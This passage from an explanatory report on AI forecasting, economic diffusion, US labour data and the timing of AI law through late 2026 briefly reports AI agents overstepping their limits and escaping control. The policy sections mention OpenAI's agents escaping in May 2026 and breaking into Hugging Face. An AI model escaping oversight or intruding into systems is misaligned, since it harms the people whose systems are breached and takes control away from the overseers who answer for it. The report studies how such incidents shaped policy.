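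Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the researchers really expect people to have AI that is better at everything and then leave it unused for generations. More likely, the questions bring different things to mind. Respondents consider particular occupations, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated, before they give a date for all occupations. Someone who has just thought about a hard case may give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in general.

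When AI Impacts combined the answers to both questions, it got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range summarizes the researchers' beliefs better than either median.

People also tend to imply later dates when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of such machines to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely such machines were to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The published estimate of 2047 combines 1,714 answers from both halves, so a different mixture of the two formats would have changed it.

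### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench tests how accurately AI systems predict events and compares them with superforecasters' results from 2024. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat those 2024 results by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

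Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the word "bullish" because many respondents who gave early dates also explained why an AI win wouldn't mean much. The human results were fixed in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions. Many of those questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. New systems also take the test every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. If 50 independent systems each had a 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance that at least one would pass this way would be 64%.

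The objection is fair, but the institute said in its blog post that the significance of the milestone was debated, and it gave the reasons in its full report. Not all superforecasters thought the test was easy, and one expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how people see their AI rivals.

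Superforecasters were the most bullish group about the benchmark score, but the dates they predicted don't show whether they were also the most bullish about AI's judgement.

### Telling people when AI might arrive

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether telling people what specialists expect changes their minds, as it should if slow forecasts came only from a lack of information. In their experiment, 2,440 US adults read about different timelines for AI development, then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the experiment.

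UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* found that reading any of the timelines made people more aware of the risk of automation, but only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a date a few years away. If so, publicising the fastest forecasts could have less effect than publicising slower ones.

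Short texts don't seem to change specialists' beliefs much either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with machine learning training or experience on how far they agreed with statements about AI, before and after a short reading. None of the readings significantly changed their beliefs, including about whether AI should be a priority.

The coronavirus experiments had more success, perhaps because participants worked out the consequences for themselves. Readers can do the same if they are told that time horizons double every few months, though they still have to trust METR's measurements and believe that the trend will continue. A reader told that AI will transform work by 2030 can't work out the date this way and has to trust whoever chose it. None of these AI experiments gave people a measured trend to extend, so they can't show whether doing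 so would work.

### When it is right to discount growth

The coronavirus also shows the danger of extending a trend too far. The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had then doubled every three days, the whole population would have been infected by early May. People who expected the growth to slow were right, though some had the wrong reason. Schonger and Sele point out that most or all exponential growth eventually reaches a limit, so an S-shaped curve may be a better long-run model.

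For decades, people who doubted the predicted dates for AGI were right too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters have historically placed AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future. The review leaves open whether forecasts have recently moved earlier because of real progress or because of the same habit. ESPAI's median was 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, and LEAP's was 24 years away in 2026, so the latest forecasts fit the 15-to-25-year pattern.

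In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before. They also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning improve at separate rates, and this model implies an inflection point in the near future.

The best time horizon has since gone from about five hours to 12 and then to about 40, which is hard to reconcile with an inflection point before February 2026. But Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make their own forecast, and their argument still holds. On an S-shaped curve with a ceiling *L*, a horizon *h* grows at the original exponential rate multiplied by (1 − *h*/*L*). If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, a 40-hour horizon would still be growing at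 96% of that rate. The doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to 3.75, far too small a change for METR to detect.

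## Slow economic effects and the judgement that little has changed

In November 2026, the month of the Riemann hypothesis proof, US unemployment was 4.0%. It had been 4.5% a year earlier, according to Carbonaro (2026) in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly pay had risen by 3% over the year and prices by about 3.7%. An average hour's pay therefore bought slightly less than before. People who judge AI by jobs, prices and daily life could reasonably conclude that little has changed, even though the time horizon in METR's tests grows about tenfold a year.

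People who track employment and people who track AI test scores can both be right about what they are watching. They reach different conclusions because diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, takes much longer than releasing a model. They make a mistake when they treat steady employment as evidence that AI has stopped improving, or rising test scores as evidence that mass unemployment is close.

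### From capability to economic effect

People have to start using a model before it can affect the economy. In March 2026, Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks people used Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but actual use of Claude covered only 33%. The gap for all language models is smaller, because the 33% leaves out other companies' models.

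Even workers who use AI may use it for only a small part of their week. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that nearly half of US workers used AI. Yet AI assisted only 5.7% of US work hours at the end of 2025. If half of all workers accounted for those hours, they would have averaged about four and a half hours of AI use in a 40-hour week.

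Firms then have to reorganise their work. If a programmer finishes a week's work in a day but the customer still approves changes once a month, the customer doesn't get the changes any sooner.

Concerns about reliability and liability slow adoption further. Anthropic says a language model could clearly speed up drug refill authorisations, but it has not seen Claude do this work. A pharmacy that let a model approve refills could still be liable for a wrong dose, so it might keep a pharmacist in charge even if the model made fewer mistakes.

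Some tasks are also beyond current AI. It can draft discharge instructions for a nurse but can't bathe a patient. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, have jobs in which Anthropic found almost no use of Claude.

The remaining tasks limit how much time AI can save. Take an invented office job of 40 hours a week, in which AI does half of the tasks ten times faster. That half shrinks from 20 hours to 2, but the other half still takes 20. The total falls to 22 hours, a saving of only 45%. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the remaining fraction of the original time is

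1 − *s* + *s*/*k*.

The other steps between capability and effect reduce the saving further:

| Assumption added | Average time saved |
|---|---|
| AI does half of the tasks ten times faster | 45% |
| People spend 5 hours a week checking its work | 32.5% |
| Only half of the firms use it | 16% |
| Such jobs make up a tenth of all work | 1.6% |

If a new model did the same tasks 100 times faster, the saving across the economy would rise only from 1.6% to about 1.9%. A tenfold improvement on a speed test would barely show up in national statistics.

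The same formula shows how the effects could later arrive quickly. Leaving aside checking and adoption, if AI sped up 90% of the tasks tenfold rather than half of them, the time saved would rise from 45% to 81%. Extending AI to the remaining tasks can therefore save much more time than making it faster at those it already does.

Saving time doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Employment then stays the same if customers want ten times as much of the product, but falls by four fifths if they want only twice as much.

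### The US labour market in 2026

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not fared worse than other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

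Lichtenberg points out that this is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warnings. But Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment runs until 2030, so it could still come true.

McCrory works for an AI company, which benefits from reassuring news about jobs, but other researchers have found much the same. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, calculates that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Brookings, a US think tank, reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure have held steady since ChatGPT's release.

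These comparisons would reveal a large shock but could miss a small one. Anthropic estimated in March that its method could detect an extra rise of about one percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The method would therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled their unemployment from 3% to 6%, but it might miss a rise of half a point.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The US labour force shrank by 1 million in the year to November, and Rainey attributes that month's fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour force. The workforce is ageing and immigration has declined, so AI isn't the obvious cause of the shrinkage.

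The clearest sign of a local effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

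Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they already employed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a government survey. Young people started jobs in occupations exposed to AI at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP data do. A Danish study, mentioned in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found similar declines without a strong link to whether firms had adopted AI. But the US gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded.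 AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

Someone in their forties with a secure office job may see no effect of AI on employment, while a graduate applying for a first programming job may see a large one. The workforce average is closer to the older worker's experience.

One might expect productivity to respond before employment. US labour productivity grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6% before the pandemic, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of McCrory's essay. AI can't explain all of the increase, because the period starts months before ChatGPT came out.

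### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers expect slow diffusion to continue. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will remain in control of AI and that its effects will unfold over decades, however quickly new models appear. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

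Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of factory electrification. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, the important measure is how quickly people put AI to use, and a new benchmark record is weak evidence about that.

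The labour market of 2026 fits their view well so far. It would also fit the early stage of a much faster change, because in the ten-times example the effects stay small as long as people still do important tasks.

The strongest reply is that some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. An attacker who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to reorganise a company or get legal approval. They also don't need a highly reliable system if failed attempts do them little harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no other firm had adopted them.

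Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, and that society should focus on making its systems more resilient. This is good advice, but defence depends on diffusion in a way that attack doesn't. Even if a company finds and fixes a weakness within a day, a hospital that takes six months to install the update is exposed until then.

Automated AI research is another exception. An AI company can use a new model in its own work before releasing it. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. An effect that large inside one company wouldn't show up in US employment figures.

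McCrory accepts that if AI began to automate innovation, standard economic models would allow for explosive growth, though he doesn't expect this soon. It is therefore reasonable to assume slow diffusion when forecasting employment, but not to dismiss cyberattacks or automated research on that basis.

### Where forecasters disagree

Karger and colleagues tested whether people who expect modest economic effects also expect modest AI progress. Their study ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and compared 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published it as a working paper.

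Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table combines the industry and policy professionals, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their results:

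| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| AI professionals | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the groups expected considerable progress in AI and almost no change in economic growth. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if it happened. They explained their forecasts mostly by slow and uneven diffusion, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

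A minority expected much faster growth, and those with the highest forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

Karger and colleagues then divided the spread in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share |
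|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

By this measure, disagreement about AI's effects contributes about 50 times as much to differences in economists' growth forecasts as disagreement about its capabilities. Economists do disagree about capabilities, with a quarter putting the chance of slow progress at 17% or less and another quarter putting it at 60% or more. But this barely affects their growth forecasts because they expect fairly similar growth in every scenario.

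The 0.3% is also somewhat too low. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about effects rather than capability. A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that about two of the 16 percentage points reflect disagreement about capability. Disagreement about effects would still be several times as large.

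The result may not apply to the dispute between economists and AI company leaders. Only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. Participants also saw historical data beside each question, which may have pulled their answers towards past growth rates.

A forecast of ordinary economic growth is therefore poor evidence that someone underrates AI. Many of these economists expected AI to improve a great deal but doubted that the economy would respond quickly.

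### What the public's answers imply

In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's economists fed the answers of 10,980 US adults from the company's August survey into a model of the economy. The answers covered AI's abilities, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make people, and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. The typical answers imply that GDP in 2030 will be 10% higher than it would be without AI, with unemployment at around 5%.

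These answers come close to the middle of Anthropic's three scenarios. The figures for tasks and unemployment are from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*:

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks using AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | +32% | nearly 12% |

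About one in ten respondents gave answers consistent with the extreme scenario. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it.

The 10% figure comes from applying the model to people's answers, and they might not recognise it as their own forecast. Spread over four years, it adds about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, bringing it to roughly 4.5%. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, their median forecast for annual growth was 2.4%, rising only to 3.5% with rapid AI progress. The surveys used different people and took place months apart, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people don't usually work out what their beliefs about AI would mean for the whole economy.

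The model may also be wrong. It leaves out recessions, government responses and advanced robots. Some economists who reviewed it doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, while others thought it underestimated how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

The implied unemployment rate of around 5% is close to the economists' median forecast for 2030 and only about one percentage point above November's rate. US unemployment could therefore look quite ordinary in 2030 even if AI is by then as capable as the typical respondent expects.

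## How the gaps have affected the timing of AI law and policy

Employment figures alone would have given governments little reason to pass AI laws by the end of 2026. Governments still acted several times from 2023 onwards, often soon after AI had done something that non-specialists could see. This suggests the hypothesis that governments act when progress becomes visible and relax when it seems to stall, so their rules fall behind what AI can do.

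The record fits the claim about visible progress fairly well but gives little support to the claim about stalls. Governments weakened and postponed AI rules, but elections, lobbying and competition with other countries explain most of those decisions better than a belief that AI had stopped improving.

### What a delay costs

If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) during a delay of *T* months. The delays in this table come from measures that the rest of the section describes:

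| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days of government access before release to partners (US order, June 2026) | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 16 months' postponement of duties for high-risk AI (EU) | 4.9-fold | 22-fold |
| 18 months before most measures start (SAFE AI Act, US draft bill) | 5.9-fold | 32-fold |
| 36 months' suspension of some state laws (US draft bill, June 2026) | 35-fold | 1,024-fold |

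Over the 18-month start-up period, horizons would grow from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours to about 240 hours (six working weeks) at the slower pace, or to 1,280 hours (32 working weeks) at the faster pace. These are extrapolations, and a 32-fold longer horizon doesn't make a model 32 times as capable or dangerous. But a legislator who remembers only METR's estimate from March 2025 would expect sixfold growth. At the faster pace, the start-up period would have to be about nine months to limit growth to that amount.

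Before start-up can begin, officials have to notice a change and agree on a response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noticing takes six months, agreeing 12 and starting up 18. At the faster pace, the horizon grows about 1,000-fold over those three years. If officials noticed immediately, it would still grow more than 300-fold over the remaining 30 months. Accurate beliefs help much more if they also lead legislators to shorten the other two steps.

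### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it used a model from a series that the company had finished training early that year. The release therefore made existing abilities visible more than it added new ones. Even GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, had a time horizon of only about three and a half minutes.

Among the local US officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed, support for regulating AI rose by 18 percentage points between spring 2022 and spring 2023. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for developers of the large models behind chatbots to its version of the EU's AI Act. That December, negotiators agreed on the final rules for general-purpose models, after France, Germany and Italy had tried to soften them. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration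 had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety and equitable access, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

These events fit the hypothesis, but the EU was already working on a law before ChatGPT, as the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Six days after ChatGPT's release, EU governments adopted a draft that covered general-purpose AI, too soon for the release to have prompted it. The release can explain why the duties became more demanding and why heads of government took an interest.

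The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, 20 months after negotiators agreed on the law. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. The rules therefore first applied to models far more capable than any the negotiators had seen.

### California's veto, and the law that followed

By September 2024, no new model had impressed the public as much as ChatGPT or GPT-4, but measured progress had sped up. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its ECI to that April, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model on September 12. On September 29, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

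The timing of Newsom's veto fits the hypothesis, but his stated reasons don't. He objected that a threshold based on a model's cost and training computation would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and he didn't argue that AI had stalled. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, and many AI companies are based in California. This opposition and the state's economic interest could explain the veto even if Newsom had an accurate picture of AI progress.

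A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. GPT-5 had disappointed the public less than eight weeks earlier, which suggests that apparent stalls in AI progress don't necessarily make politicians lose interest in regulation.

SB 53 is a much weaker law than SB 1047 would have been. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework that describes its practices only in general terms. Bullock still approves of the law's light touch, so its weakness doesn't necessarily mean that legislators underrated AI.

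### The turn towards competitiveness in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Biden's order had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and to report on those with potential military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI's future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

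These decisions didn't follow a stall in AI progress. OpenAI's o3 had just surprised many specialists with its results, and GPT-5 was still six months from launch. The change of government is a much simpler explanation. Beliefs about AI may have played a part, since Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a common view among Trump's officials that others greatly exaggerated AI's capabilities, but the officials already held this view when they took office.

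That spring, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI rules to a budget bill. The ban, as quoted in Lawfare, would have stopped states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", even without any federal standards. The House passed the bill in May, but the Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

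The 99 senators who voted against the ban did not necessarily want states to regulate AI. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposes such bans, attributes the result to how the drafters had adapted the proposal to the rules for budget bills. Senator Ted Cruz soon promised to revive the proposal. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November and signed an order to create a national framework a month later. GPT-5's poor reception may have helped the case against regulation by then, but supporters of the ban had been making that case since before the launch.

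The EU's delay is even harder to explain with the hypothesis. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that analyse CVs, school exams or loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The duties were to start in August 2026 but now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU published the change on July 24, 2026, nine days before the old deadline.

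European companies had asked for a pause in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and the Commission proposed the delay even though its president, Ursula von der Leyen, expected very rapid progress.

The official reasons were practical and economic. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, presented the delay as a way to make Europe more competitive and increase legal certainty. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also mentions the aim of giving companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the duties start. The EU completed the delay after Mythos had alarmed governments, but the decision wasn't necessarily inconsistent with that alarm, because rules for CV-sorting software would do little to stop a model from hacking. The EU also tightened some rules in the same law, which bans AI systems that make nude images of real people.

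International summits changed in the same direction. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas Bletchley had focused on safety. The same month, the longest measured time horizon more than doubled.

### How Mythos changed US policy

METR published much shorter doubling times in January 2026, but no comparable change in US policy followed. Claude Mythos Preview had a faster effect in April because officials could see the danger without understanding a trend line. Three days after its release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then-Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was receptive to Bessent's concerns.

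The administration then changed course several times:

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 5 | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| May 21 | Trump postpones an order that would let companies submit models for testing up to 90 days before release |
| June 2 | Trump signs a revised order with a limit of 30 days |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
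| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the ban |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord |

Platformer attributes the administration's new interest in testing to Anthropic's Mythos. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but Axios also traces the change to Mythos, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos's capabilities.

Trump had no new evidence that Mythos was less dangerous when he postponed the order in May, so the model can't explain the delay. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called the president shortly before the scheduled signing. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice. Trump told reporters he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China.

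Disputes between agencies over who should test the models were another obstacle, and Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that preparations for Trump's summit in China also took up time. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found that the signed order differed from the May draft mainly by shortening the access period and giving the Commerce Secretary a role. Some industry officials had wanted the period to be only 14 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that opponents of regulation still dominated the administration's policy, although Mythos had seemed likely to change that policy dramatically.

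### A legislator's account of what changed

On June 4, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish information about their safety practices and submit to independent audits. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill.

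Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that Mythos had demonstrated AI's enormous risk "in an instant". She was frustrated that Congress doesn't pass laws faster when a technology speeds up. Obernolte likewise called the draft a response to the rapid advance of a "critical technology", in a statement quoted by ArcaMax.

Trahan also had a political reason to mention Mythos. Many in her own party opposed the draft's three-year suspension of state laws on AI development, and a sudden danger helped to justify the compromise. Obernolte had already spent months looking for a Democratic partner, so Mythos probably hastened an agreement that the two sides might have reached anyway.

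On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. That is fast for Congress, but introducing a bill is only the first step. Eleven AI bills cleared committees that summer, and none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The summer's incidents and the September accord

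OpenAI's agents began escaping in May 2026, but the company didn't disclose the escapes until the end of July. Legislators who hadn't heard of them couldn't respond, so secrecy explains the lack of a response in those months better than any failure to understand the evidence.

Once the incidents were public, campaigners used them to demand binding rules. On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked Trump to publish his administration's confidential framework for reviewing models under the June order. On September 16, the group and a broad coalition told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set safety standards.

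Trump chose a voluntary accord. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it on September 29, along with OpenAI's president and Musk for xAI. They agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a ten-person board to oversee it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

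*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. The accord came about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which fits the idea that visible events prompt action. The midterm elections were also five weeks away, and Rugaber and colleagues write that the meeting aimed to address Americans' fears about AI. The incidents may explain why Trump wanted a safety agreement, but he chose self-policing while campaigners were using the same incidents to argue for law.

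The incidents did not lead other governments to demand strict rules either. On September 2, all G20 members endorsed a US-backed framework that favours light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), issued the same day, opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and science.

### The bills of December 2026

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said that a reported bill from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar still seemed far from a deal. It also reported that the Republican chair of a powerful House committee supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue".

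Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November's elections and will take control in January. The result is weak evidence that voters demanded AI laws, because few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI (Fortune). It could still affect when Congress votes on AI bills, since the majority party largely controls which bills reach a vote.

By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

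- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set safety standards that models must meet.

None of them would override stronger state laws. Nineteen months earlier, the House had voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for a decade. Legislators' positions had changed considerably, but eight months after Mythos, Congress had still not passed a binding law on frontier AI. At METR's November rate, time horizons would grow nearly fivefold in that time.

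### Why majorities for regulation didn't produce it sooner

Before Mythos, most Americans already wanted the government involved in AI. In Anthropic's survey of November and December 2025, 71% of respondents and 68% of Republicans said the government should take part in developing and regulating AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The public's low expectations of AI progress therefore can't have been the main obstacle to regulation.

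Lack of public urgency better explains the delay in AI rules. At the end of 2025, only 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. When Anthropic asked about eight areas of AI policy, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role only for privacy and child safety. A politician could postpone rules for frontier models without losing many votes.

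The effect of mistaken beliefs about AI progress is hard to separate from the effect of AI's low priority among voters, because someone who expects AI to change little by 2030 has less reason to make it a voting issue. To measure the effect of beliefs, researchers could ask legislators for forecasts before a vote, then compare the votes of those who gave different forecasts but face similar voters and lobbying. No one has done this because too few legislators answer surveys.

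Lobbying best explains the May 21 postponement, because the president, the model and the evidence of danger were the same as days earlier. Lobbying can also work by changing beliefs, for example if a lobbyist convinces a president that testing would slow companies down a lot.

Accurate beliefs about AI's speed might even delay regulation. An official who thinks AI will soon decide the balance of power has strong reasons both to regulate it and to fear falling behind China. The public seems to weigh these concerns differently from Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten US adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

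The delay in 2026 mostly came after officials had noticed the problem. Bessent and Powell reacted to Mythos within days, but Trump took about two months to sign a voluntary order. Mistaken beliefs probably mattered more earlier, when officials dismissed warnings about abilities that no model had yet shown.

### Rules made in haste

Alarm can lead to bad rules as well as faster ones. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those inside the United States. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The department lifted the ban 18 days later, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

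People disagree about how serious the weakness behind the ban was. Bullock argues that even if the ban was justified, the government was unprepared. It improvised with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. He wants Congress to build expertise in federal agencies before an emergency, because agencies can't acquire it within days or months.

Legislators can also act on predicted effects that haven't appeared. Trahan notes that company leaders predict mass job losses by 2030, but that employment data don't yet clearly show any effect of AI. To gather evidence first, her draft would require employers to report when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and the government to track job changes in at least 15 occupations. Such rules would do little harm if the predictions prove wrong, but collecting data wouldn't help workers who lost their jobs in the meantime.

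Another danger is that a law will depend on tests nobody knows how to do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal AI rules and found that the proposal's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. A company could then formally comply with a requirement without anyone learning whether its model was safe.

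### Duties triggered by measured capability

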